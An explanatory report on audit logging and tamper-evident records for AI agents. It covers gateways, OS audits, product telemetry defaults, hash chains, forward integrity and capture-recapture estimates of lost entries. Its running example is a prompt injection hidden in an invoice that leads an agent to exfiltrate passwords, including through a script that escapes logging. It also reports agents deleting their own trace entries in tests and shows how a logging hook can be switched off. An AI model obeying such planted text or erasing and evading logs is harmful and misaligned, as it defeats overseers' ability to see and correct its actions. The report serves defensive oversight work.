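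A gateway produces cleaner evidence for the calls that go through it. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers that does much of what a gateway does. It intercepts tool calls before they run, saves each tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision, and signs the records. Across 1,000 consecutive calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible when a model takes seconds to reply. It records the immediate caller and the session but not every caller further up the chain, so its attribution is weaker. It would also log `summarise.sh` as a single command. A company can close part of this gap by blocking all outgoing connections except those through the gateway. The script's message would then either fail or appear in the gateway's log.

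Of the five places, only the operating system would reliably record the read itself. Windows and Linux can both log each time a program opens a chosen file, whether the program is the harness, a script or something the script started. An administrator has to turn this on for particular files or folders, and usually wouldn't for a whole disk, because backup programs and virus scanners open files constantly. The entry will name the bookkeeper's account whether the agent or the bookkeeper opened the file. To tell the two apart, an investigator must trace the processes from the script back to the harness, so the log also needs to record which program started which.

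When the target is a company's own database or file server, its log is the most authoritative evidence of what changed there. But a call that the harness refused never reaches the target, so it isn't in that log. In the invoice example, the target belongs to the attacker, who is unlikely to share the log. The nearest substitute is the company's own record of outgoing connections. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so that record would typically include the address, the time and the amount of data, but not the passwords.

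A state comparison checks the folder after a run against a copy saved beforehand, and it needs nothing from the agent or its tools. It catches any lasting change to the folder, however the agent made it, so it works very well for checking an agent that edits code. It would find nothing in the original invoice example, which had no script, because the agent only read files and sent a message.

For an agent with access to secrets, a reasonable minimum is a harness trace that includes arguments, a file audit of the few folders that hold credentials, and a log of outgoing connections. These would cover both versions of the invoice example, though an investigator would still have to match their entries by time and process.

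### Checking the agent's account against independent records

Vispute and Kadam, who work on Oracle's cloud service, suggest collecting two accounts of every run and comparing them. The agent writes the first, recording for each step its intention, the tool calls it made, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. Three interceptors produce the second, which the agent has no part in writing.

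- A wrapper around each local MCP server copies every request and response.
- A hook in the command shell logs each command before it runs.
- A background program logs the creation, modification and deletion of files in the agent's working folders.

The agent can read these logs but has no permission to change them. After the run, a separate program compares the logs with the agent's own account. It looks for actions the agent left out, actions it reported but never took, and differences in the tool or its inputs, then calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent reports that it searched the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. They acknowledge that the interceptors can check only what the agent did, not its stated reasoning.

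Vispute and Kadam say that a preliminary deployment on a fault-finding agent informed their design, but they have not reported a test. Their planned evaluation would measure average fidelity and the types of mismatch, and experts would rate the stated intention at 50 randomly chosen steps.

Until those results exist, the invoice example gives some idea of how the interceptors might perform. If the agent reads `passwords.txt` through a local MCP file server, the wrapper logs the call, and the comparison would flag it if the agent had left it out of its own account. If the agent uses a file reader built into the harness, all three interceptors miss the call because it does not go through an MCP server or the shell, and the background program does not log reads. The interceptors do a little better in the script version, because the shell hook should log the commands inside a shell script. If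 the agent had written the script in Python, the hook would log only the command that started Python.

Vispute and Kadam also state that the agent cannot disable the shell hook. This seems optimistic, because the hook relies on a standard bash feature that a script can normally switch off with one command. The hook would log that command before it stopped working, so a reviewer would see a sign of tampering but not what came after it. An operating-system audit of file reads and network connections would close most of these gaps. Comparing two accounts is a sound idea, and it doesn't depend on these particular interceptors.

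### What products record by default

The default settings of current products often leave out the field that the example rule needs. In the OpenTelemetry standard's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the only field required in every record of a tool call is the type of operation, `execute_tool`. The tool's name is recommended, while the arguments and the result are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A product can therefore follow the conventions fully and still export a trace that doesn't show which file an agent read.

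OpenTelemetry has good reasons for this, since prompts and results are often large and private, and the people who debug a system shouldn't necessarily be able to read them. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. The copy of the bad invoice could be stored this way. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and still had no official release there by 21 August.

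Claude Code exports nothing to a company's own systems until someone turns the export on. Even then, it omits tool arguments, including file paths, unless an administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. With that setting, it truncates individual values longer than 512 characters and limits the whole set of arguments to about 4,000 characters. These limits leave room for a file path but not for the full text of a long outgoing message.

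Recording what the agent read takes more work. An administrator has to turn on tracing, which is still in beta, and a separate setting for content. Claude Code then saves the text of the files it reads, up to a default limit of 60 KB, but it saves no content for images or PDFs. Most invoices are PDFs, so the white paragraph could be missing from the trace even with these settings on. The remaining option is to log the full requests to the model, which should contain the invoice in whatever form the model received it. Claude Code can write these requests to files without truncating them.

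Anthropic prevents the settings file in a code repository from turning telemetry on or redirecting it, but that file can still turn event export off unless the company's managed settings or the user's environment already fix the value. An administrator who wants a dependable log should therefore set that value centrally.

The large cloud platforms make a similar distinction between administration and use. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the CloudTrail log records administrative actions by default, such as a change to the permissions on a storage folder. It records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns on logging for them ("data events"). Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, logs prompts and responses only if the customer turns that on. Microsoft's Azure automatically logs changes to a customer's resources, but it collects logs of reads inside a storage account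 only after the customer creates a diagnostic setting. If `passwords.txt` were in cloud storage with these defaults, the logs would show a change to its folder's permissions but not the theft of its contents.

### Two reported gaps and their present state

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, sends its audit records to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. Each entry includes the user, the time, the application and the files Copilot used. Microsoft stores the text of the prompt and answer separately. This default is better than those of Claude Code and OpenTelemetry because it names the files. But in August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, showed that when he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot wrote the summary but the audit entry did not list the file.

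Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers that month and told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. Log entries from before the fix may therefore omit files that Copilot read. An empty file list is worse than having no file field, because it looks like evidence that Copilot read nothing. Without the field, a careful auditor would conclude that the log could not show whether the user had complied with the rule. With an empty list, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the user had complied.

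The other gap concerned Claude Cowork, a desktop agent like the bookkeeper's. In a help page archived on 31 March 2026, Anthropic said Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets a company's security staff retrieve records of how employees use Claude. It told companies that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Companies could export Cowork's events through OpenTelemetry, but Anthropic said this did not replace audit logging.

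Anthropic has since closed much of this gap for its largest customers. It added functions for local sessions on 11 August 2026, according to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story*. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta that returns one transcript per session, with prompts, responses and tool activity, plus a verified user identity and timestamps. The beta excluded Claude Code on the web and sessions run through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* now lists Cowork and Claude Code sessions without the beta label.

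The Compliance API is available to Enterprise customers but not to those on the smaller Team plan, and the organisation's main owner has to turn it on. Anthropic's announcement lists the content of web and MCP tool calls but doesn't mention files that the agent reads locally, so the read of `passwords.txt` may not appear. The ordinary audit log export contains even less. Anthropic says it covers the past 180 days and identifies chats and projects without their titles or contents.

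Descriptions of Cowork's OpenTelemetry export also conflict. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* mentions events for files that the agent reads or modifies, and Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, describes the export as including full detail. Both are hard to reconcile with the metadata-only default in Anthropic's monitoring documentation, so the accounts may describe different versions or settings. A company can check in a few minutes by putting a harmless file with a distinctive name in a folder, asking the agent to read it, and searching the exported log for the name. Given Korman's discovery, it would be wise to repeat the test with several wordings of the request.

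Hyrax also objects that the new transcripts record an agent's activity but can't confirm that anyone properly granted its access. That information belongs in the user, rule and approval fields rather than in a transcript of the conversation. An auditor would need the company's own records of who gave the agent its permissions, and when.

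## How can anyone tell that a log is unaltered and complete?

A log is unaltered if its entries are the same as when the recorder wrote them, and complete if every relevant action has an entry. Auditors need a log to be both. Cryptography can reveal most alterations, but to find an action that has no entry, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log.

### A hash chain over four entries

A hash function calculates a fingerprint, called a hash, of any piece of data. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different inputs that give the same hash. A hash chain applies the function to each log entry together with the previous hash:

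h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Since h(2) depends on h(1) and h(3) depends on h(2), each hash depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose a log holds four entries from the invoice example, and someone later edits entry 3 to name a harmless invoice. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
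|---|---|---|
| 1. Listed the folder | `3f9a` | `3f9a` |
| 2. Read `invoice-17.pdf` | `c07e` | `c07e` |
| 3. Read `passwords.txt`, edited to `invoice-18.pdf` | `81d2` | `5b60` |
| 4. Sent a message to an outside address | `e4b5` | `09fc` |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 3. If the editor also replaces the stored `81d2` with `5b60`, entry 3 passes, but entry 4 fails because its hash was calculated from `81d2`. To hide one edit, the editor has to replace every later hash as well.

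### Three ways around the chain

Someone who controls the whole file can easily replace every later hash. The formula is public, so the editor can recalculate the chain from entry 3 onwards and save the right-hand column of the table as the stored hashes, and the check will pass. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes biosecurity checks for AI agents that design genetic sequences, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. That log's chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without administrative control, but an administrator could rewrite it unnoticed.

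Someone can also delete entries from the end of the log. If entry 4 is removed, entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain, because none of their hashes depends on it. This is a serious weakness, since an intruder will most want to remove the newest entries, which record what they just did. In the invoice example, the last of the four entries records the outgoing message.

The third problem is an unrecorded action. If the harness never writes an entry for the message, the next hash covers the next entry it does write, and the chain shows no break. Numbering the entries doesn't help when the recorder assigns each number as it writes, because an unwritten entry never gets a number and so leaves no gap.

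The standard remedies deal with the first two problems to different degrees, and none of them solves the third.

| Measure | Rewriting the whole file | Cutting off the end |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage, where programs can add entries but not change them | Prevented, unless the attacker administers the storage | Prevented, on the same condition |
| Signatures with a key the agent cannot reach | Detected | Not detected |
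| Copies of the latest hash and entry count, held by an outsider | Detected for entries up to the last copy | Detected for entries up to the last copy |
| Forward integrity, where the recorder's secret key changes with every entry | Detected for entries made before the attacker took over | Noticed only if the log should have continued |

**Append-only storage.** In the invoice example, the agent could edit a transcript on the bookkeeper's computer, but not a copy that the harness had already sent to storage where the bookkeeper's account can only add files. This protects the log well against the agent, but less well against the company that runs the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator keeps its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust that operator.

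A recorder can sign each new hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who rewrites the chain then can't sign the new hashes unless they can also use the private key. The invoice agent runs under the bookkeeper's account and can read any key file the bookkeeper can read, so the key should belong to a separate account or signing service. Signatures don't reveal whether entries were removed from the end of the log. If the log now ends at hash 3, that hash still has the valid signature it received when it was the newest. Nian and colleagues place signed logs at the top of their integrity scale, but a signed log can still be missing its last hour of entries.

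If an auditor holds a copy of the hash `e4b5` and the entry count 4, neither a rewritten log nor a shortened one will match. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package for agents that relies on an outside witness to hold such copies. The package's author, Brian Kuan, hopes to earn money by hosting the witness, but the argument for having one is sound. A vendor that keeps the copies itself can confirm that its log is intact but can't prove this to its customers. Entries made since the last copy can still be altered or removed without detection, so more frequent copies leave fewer entries exposed.

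Bellare and Yee defined **forward integrity** in 1997 for a machine that is trustworthy until an attacker takes it over. The recorder and a remote verifier start with the same secret key. For each entry, the recorder uses the current key to compute a tag, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over at entry 500 finds key 500 and can forge everything from then on, but can't reverse the hash to get key 499 and forge earlier entries. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a method that also makes the earlier entries unreadable to the attacker.

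How much forward integrity helps the bookkeeper depends on when the agent gained control of the recorder. It protects the entries for the read and the message if the agent gained control only after sending the passwords, but an agent that had control before opening `passwords.txt` could have written anything in both entries.

### Tree-shaped logs

Checking a long hash chain is slow. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that proving one random event belongs to a chain of 80 million events might require 800 MB of data. The same proof requires 3 KB in their tree-shaped log.

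The tree is a Merkle tree, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains with four records. Applied to the four log entries, it works as follows:

1. The recorder hashes each entry separately to get a1, a2, a3 and a4.
2. It hashes these in pairs: left = H(a1, a2) and right = H(a3, a4).
3. It hashes the two results to get a single top hash, H(left, right), and gives this to auditors.

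To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the owner supplies the entry and two hashes, a4 and left. The auditor calculates a3 from the entry, then right, then the top hash, and compares the result with the saved top hash. Each doubling of the log adds one more hash to the proof, so a tree of 80 million entries needs about 27.

A similar short proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, so an auditor can keep only the latest top hash and still detect a rewrite. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when something else did the signing.

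Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's owner is dishonest from the start, a more pessimistic assumption than the one behind forward integrity. Their design needs at least one honest auditor, and the programs that submit events must pass each new top hash to auditors immediately. Auditors must also compare the hashes they receive, because a dishonest owner could show each of them a different log. An owner who could predict which entries would go unchecked could alter them without being detected.

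### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined most of these techniques in a recorder for AI agents and measured what each layer costs. For every action, the recorder writes an event with eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy check
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the material the agent had consumed
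- the versions of the code
- any delegation from another agent

It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between model versions and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

The recorder converts each event to a fixed binary format, so that the same event always gives the same hash, and links the events into a chain. After every 100 events, it builds a hash tree with top hash M(t) and hashes this together with the previous batch's result: R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)). If someone later removes a whole batch, the recomputed result for the next batch no longer matches the recorded one. The recorder then publishes R(t), only 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can rewrite unnoticed.

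The contents of the events never go on the blockchain. The recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of 1,000 without exposing the rest.

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed 10,000 artificial events in each configuration.

| Configuration, each adding to the one above | Median time per event | 99% of events took no longer than | Size per event |
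|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 30.7 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Eight-part events in the fixed format | 6.0 microseconds | 10.0 microseconds | 476 bytes |
| Hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 76.8 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| Trees | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
| Signed blockchain messages | 47.6 microseconds | 30.0 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

Even 30 milliseconds is negligible here, and it occurs only once per batch. A replay of 38 events from real programming agents showed the same pattern.

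Blockchain fees depend heavily on the network. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the projected cost was $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These figures are rough because they combine measured usage with assumed prices. Smaller batches cost more but leave less of the log exposed. At one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of the log unprotected. A batch of 10 reduces that to 10 seconds but raises the fee on the cheaper network to $22.95. The bookkeeper's run has only 43 actions, too few to fill a batch of 100, so a recorder for short tasks should also publish at the end of each run.

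The team tested detection by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at every position except the final entry. Adding trees caught all ten, because the recorder had already saved the final entry's hash when it closed the batch. This fails if an intruder can also delete the saved hashes, and the team concedes that detecting a missing end after a takeover requires a copy on another machine. Only the version with published hashes detected a fork, where someone keeps two valid histories and shows each to a different person.

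Few companies need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, so it would be enough for the bookkeeper's employer. Publishing on a blockchain makes sense when two organisations may end up in a dispute and haven't agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that the recorder isn't meant to guarantee a complete log. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in any of its layers.

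### Actions that never reach the log

Logs can lose entries even when nobody attacks them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records silently disappeared when two programs wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that agents have also deleted entries from their own traces in tests, sometimes without being asked.

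Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, shows that a crash can remove entries from a hash-chained log without the chain's check detecting the loss. Shaw tested a program that allows or refuses each tool call and saves its decision in a database before it answers. Shaw deliberately weakened one version so that the database confirmed each save slightly before the data reached the disk, then crashed that database in five runs. The log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run, and every chain still passed its check.

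With the normal setting, the database confirms a save only after writing it to disk, and if saving fails, the program gives no decision. Shaw tested this version in 70 runs, 65 of them with one of 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the chain.

To provide this guarantee, the server spent about 45% of its time per decision saving the record. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays, which is plenty for a few agents but may not be enough for thousands. All the measurements come from one laptop.

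The program also recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client, and another 4,548 answers came after the two-second limit at which a client would normally have given up. An auditor who finds "allowed" in this log therefore can't conclude that the call ran. Depending on a setting, the client either refuses a call that gets no answer or lets it run and saves a note that it ran without a decision. The default is to let the call run, so a company that wants such calls refused has to change the setting.

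Shaw assumes that every call goes through the program. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why cryptography cannot replace that assumption. Suppose an agent sent two emails, both with approval, and logged both. If it had also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log, the log and its signatures would be identical. Someone who reads only the log therefore cannot tell whether every email had approval.

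One unapproved email is enough to refute the claim that an agent sent only approved emails, provided the approval records are complete. Supporting the claim takes more evidence. Someone other than the agent or its operators must have written a record that would show any unapproved email.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented case in a setting like a law firm. An agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Comparing the two records reveals the gap, but explaining it would require a further record, such as which program connected to the gateway.

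Most agents have no such independent record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the harness was the only writer. Readers of the harness's record could often work out what had gone wrong in a run, but the best of them noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. Zhao reports that, in the same project, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, because the harness had chained them like any others. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

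### Estimating how many actions are missing

Comparing two logs of the same activity reveals the actions that one of them missed. It can also give an estimate of how many actions both missed, through capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals.

Suppose one log records 60 actions, another records 50, and 30 appear in both. The second log caught 30 of the first log's 60 actions, which is half. If it catches half of all actions, its 50 entries imply a total of 100. In general, with n1 and n2 entries and m in common:

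N = n1 × n2 / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the logs hold 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different actions, so about 20 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that the logs miss actions independently. Logs that share a network connection or a disk tend to fail together, which increases their overlap and lowers the estimate. If the same two logs had 40 actions in common, the estimate would fall to 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The logs would hold 70 different actions between them, so only 5 would appear to be missing. If the agent had really taken 100 actions, 30 would be missing.

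Theodoro tested the method on a live rig. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions against test tools, and a separate ledger, hidden from the estimator, counted the true number of actions. The calling programs and the receiving services each produced a log, and a third, end-state record showed what had changed and what had been sent out by the end of a run. In the main test, Theodoro simultaneously killed the two relays that forwarded the logs, then restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later.

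Because the two forwarded logs failed together, Theodoro treated them as one list and the end-state record as the other, then applied the formula above. The end-state record also misses actions, but for a different reason. It can't show a change that the agent later overwrote or undid.

Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no record. The estimate was typically within four actions of the true count. Theodoro also calculated a range around each estimate that should contain the true count 95% of the time.

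| Runs counted | Ranges that contained the true count |
|---|---|
| Runs that passed the integrity checks | 269 of 277 (97%) |
| All planned runs, with the 23 set aside counted as failures | 269 of 300 (90%) |
| The same 277 runs, without the end-state record | 10 of 277 (4%) |

Theodoro's criterion, set in advance, was a true success rate of at least 90% after allowing for chance. The 277 runs meet it. If the other 23 are counted as failures, the plausible rates range from 86% to 93%, so the result is inconclusive. Most of the 23 had timing faults, and the laptop's power log shows that most of those occurred near a period of sleep or low battery. This suggests that the faults had little to do with the estimator, so 97% is probably the fairer figure. However, that figure comes from a single rig and from runs that reused the same recorded sessions.

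The last row matters most for designing a logging system. With only the two forwarded logs, the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, because both logs had lost the same stretch of time. Another log of the same kind, sent through the same relays, would not have helped much.

Theodoro simulated the loss of entries from complete logs used in four earlier studies. When entries disappeared one at a time and records matched exactly, about 95% of the ranges contained the true count. Results were far worse under other conditions.

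| Simulated condition | Ranges that contained the true count |
|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, without a shared identifier | 89% for office tasks, 40% for infrastructure tasks |
| A tool that ran many actions in one call, which no log listed separately | 76% |
| A log that lost all of a script's entries together | 47% |
| Losses in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 56% |
| One-fifth more loss among actions the end-state record could not show | 19% |

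The ranges would have given an auditor no reason to suspect these failures. In the worst case, the ranges were barely wider than when the method worked. Theodoro added the last two conditions after the planned tests. A wider range corrected for the block losses in the office tasks. False entries are even more damaging, because when 5% of the lines in all three logs were forged, no range contained the true count.

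Theodoro concludes that the estimate is usable only under six conditions, which someone has to verify from the design of the system:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If one does, its last number is the answer and there is nothing to estimate.
2. Records of the same action carry an exact shared identifier that the model cannot change.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, including those inside scripts, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
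4. One of the records is of a different kind, such as the end state.
5. Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as all the others.
6. The calculated range allows for losses in blocks.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check because it concerns actions that are no longer in the logs. The first condition suggests a simpler approach for new systems, numbering every call at a gateway that the agent cannot bypass. In the simulations, this counter gave narrower ranges than the estimate when losses were independent, but it failed when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway.

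The method would not help the bookkeeper much. Theodoro counts only actions that change something or send data out, so the total would not include the read of `passwords.txt`. An estimate is also only a number, so it might show that one outgoing message was missing, but not where the message went.

### When only the text is left

Sometimes no log survives, for example when someone has pasted the agents' output into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian et al., 2026) tests a method that can then recover part of the history, if somebody set it up beforehand. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor who holds the keys scores the text one short stretch at a time and looks for points where the best-matching key changes.

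The method attributed most of the words correctly and recovered the boundaries between agents' passages fairly well. The recovered passages overlapped the true ones by 81% to 84%, and the recovered order of agents scored 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the true order.

In a separate test where the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the attribution score fell sharply to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, so the method did no better than chance if the score is a simple share of correct answers. The tests didn't include an attacker who rewrites the text to destroy the patterns.

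## Is visibility a security measure?

A complete, unaltered log of the attack in the invoice example would show how the attacker got the passwords, but the attacker would still have them. Security engineers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether such a record counts as protection. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and includes live monitoring as well as stored logs. Whether visibility is a security measure depends partly on which of the two a company has.

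### A record stops nothing

The case against counting visibility as protection is short:

1. A security measure prevents unauthorised use of a computer or the information in it.
2. A record of an act doesn't prevent the act.
3. A record is therefore not a security measure.

The first premise is close to the definition in a founding text of the field, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe security there as techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or its contents, and write that a secure system aims to prevent all unauthorised use.

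They also discuss the opposite view, called compromise recording, which is the suggestion that a mechanism that reliably records a loss can replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. An army that knows the enemy has its tactical plan can draw up another, which makes the stolen one worthless. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet works similarly, because a thief can get in only by damaging the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will notice. Their computer example is a record of the date and time each file was last used. If nobody can tamper with the record and the system reports it to the file's owner, it may help the owner discover a theft.

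Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording intrusions would work well as a security measure on computers. Copying a file usually causes no physical damage, and a clever intruder can undo any other traces, including the stored records of tampering, so discovery is hard to guarantee. Keeping copies of a log's hashes on an outside machine now makes it much harder to erase those traces, but someone still has to look at the log. Even then, a bookkeeper who reads that someone opened `passwords.txt` at 10:14 might not worry if their agent was working in that folder at the time.

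One objection to the first premise is that it demands too much. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves concede that nobody knows how to build a system without flaws. Some rules also can't be enforced in advance. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of copyright, where a researcher has to read a document before deciding whether the intended use needs permission. It also describes a doctor who urgently needs the records of another practice's patient. The doctor could present an ID and a brief reason, get temporary access, and answer for it when someone audits the log.

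An agent asked to find the invoices in a mixed folder has to open files to learn which ones are invoices, so a strict rule against opening files that aren't invoices would stop it from doing the job.

Someone who holds the first position can accept all of this and reply that the protection comes from the person who cancels the stolen passwords, not from the log. That is true, but a smoke alarm doesn't put out fires either, and people install one because they expect it to reduce the damage. Judging logs by the same test is more useful than applying a definition of security, and it leads to the second position.

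### A record shortens the harm

Many harms keep growing after the first act, but someone who knows about them can often stop the growth. A record that lets that person find out sooner reduces the damage. Lampson (2004) adds in *Computer Security in the Real World* that an undetected attack is much more dangerous than an obvious one, because the attacker can repeat it and the victims don't know to change their plans or call the police.

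A simple model shows how much this is worth:

loss = first-act loss + hourly loss × (detection time + response time)

Detection time is the time between the harmful act and its discovery, and response time is the time from discovery until someone stops the harm.

| | Mostly gradual harm | Mostly immediate harm |
|---|---|---|
| First-act loss | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Hourly loss | $1,000 | $10 |
| Total loss if the delay is 72 hours | $82,000 | $80,720 |
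| Total loss if the delay is 1 hour | $11,000 | $80,010 |
| Saving from the shorter delay | $71,000 (87%) | $710 (0.9%) |

The same improvement in speed is worth a hundred times more in the first incident than in the second. In the same model, a preventive control that blocked only one attempt in a hundred would save an average of $807 per attempt when the harm is mostly immediate, which is more than the faster response saves. When the harm is mostly gradual, the control would have to block about 87 attempts in a hundred to save as much as the faster response.

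Detection time and response time add up, so a fast alert can't make up for a slow response. Suppose the 72 hours consist of 48 hours to detect the problem and 24 to respond. An alert that cuts detection to one hour still leaves a delay of 25 hours and a loss of $35,000 in the first incident. A detailed log can also shorten the response. If it records which file the agent read, the bookkeeper can start changing the passwords in that file without first working out what the attacker has.

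The model doesn't account for the fact that losses rarely grow at a steady rate. A thief might hold a password for three days and then empty an account within a minute, so only a response within those three days would prevent the loss. The model also covers only one incident. If the same hidden instruction would work again on next month's invoices, discovering the first theft could prevent a second loss of $80,000. Visibility may therefore be useful even when it comes too late to stop the incident it reveals.

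The main objection to this position is the speed at which agents act. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent without a person in the loop may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents can be built to automatically log their own activity in detail, but that their speed and scale are too great for traditional monitoring. In the invoice example, the agent sends the passwords out about two seconds after it reads `passwords.txt`.

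Other harms develop too slowly to notice. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens, interviews and hires candidates for a company over a long period. A bias in its decisions might become apparent only when someone looks at how many companies use such agents. No single log entry would look wrong, so investigators would need records that companies had kept for years.

The best reply to the objection about speed is to automate the response. Chan and colleagues propose that a program monitor agents in real time and pause a suspicious action until someone confirms that the user approved it, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. They acknowledge that the program can catch only problems it can recognise immediately, such as a leak of sensitive data or a breach of a clear limit.

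They also point out that live monitoring doesn't require anyone to store logs. For example, a filter in a messaging service can delete a harmful message without keeping a record of the conversation. So the argument from speed supports monitoring more directly than audit logging. The log is useful later, when someone has to work out what to repair and whether the problem could happen again.

A buyer shouldn't assume that an auditable agent is closely watched. Nian and colleagues measure the delay between a violation and its discovery but leave it out of their formal test for auditability. A system could pass the test even if its owner discovered thefts a year after they happened.

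### A record deters

Lampson argues that security outside computing rests on value, locks and punishment. Most house locks discourage casual intruders but wouldn't stop a determined burglar. The risk of punishment discourages many of the people whom locks don't. A potential thief compares the value of the goods with the severity of the punishment multiplied by the probability of receiving it.

Suppose a theft would bring in $5,000 and the penalty is equivalent to $50,000. If the chance of punishment is 2%, the expected penalty is $1,000 and the theft pays. If a good log raises the chance to 20%, the expected penalty is $10,000 and the theft no longer pays. The log deters the thief only if the thief knows about it beforehand.

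Lampson concludes that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing attackers are more important than prevention. In *Information Accountability* (2007), Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to privacy. They would rely more on holding people accountable for how they use information than on restricting access to it. *Beyond Secrecy* (2007) describes the log this would require, which would record where data came from, how people used it and which rules applied, as well as ordinary transactions. Cryptography would serve mainly to make the log unalterable rather than to keep the data secret.

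Accountability in this sense doesn't guarantee deterrence. Under the definition that Feigenbaum and colleagues favour, someone is accountable to a policy if any violation carries a nonzero chance of being punished. A chance of one in a million would meet that definition but deter almost nobody. They count a penalty as punishment only if it is a consequence of the violation and leaves the violator worse off than if the violation, and everything it caused, had never happened. A thief who sells a stolen book for $5,000 and pays a $1,000 fine has therefore not been punished.

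One objection is that many attackers can't be punished. Lampson says this of national security, where there are no police or courts to do it, so mistakes matter more. The person who hid the white paragraph in the invoice may be just as safe. The bookkeeper's log would contain a web address but probably not a name, and the attacker could be in any country.

A defender of deterrence can reply that a record may still influence the other parties, which are the agent, its user, its operator and its developer.

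The agent is the least likely of them to be deterred. The definition of punishment doesn't exclude software, but a fine costs a model nothing, and the threat of shutdown or replacement would deter a model only if it considered that threat when choosing an action. Even then, the threat wouldn't have helped in the invoice example, because the agent probably treated the white paragraph as a legitimate instruction and had no reason to think it was breaking a rule. An agent with an aim of its own might consider the chance of discovery, but it could tamper with the log, as agents have done in tests, instead of obeying the rule.

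Developers can use records of bad behaviour to retrain a model, but this corrects the model rather than deterring it. Retraining also has limits. Nian and colleagues argue that audit records will remain important even as training improves, because many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals, which can change after training ends.

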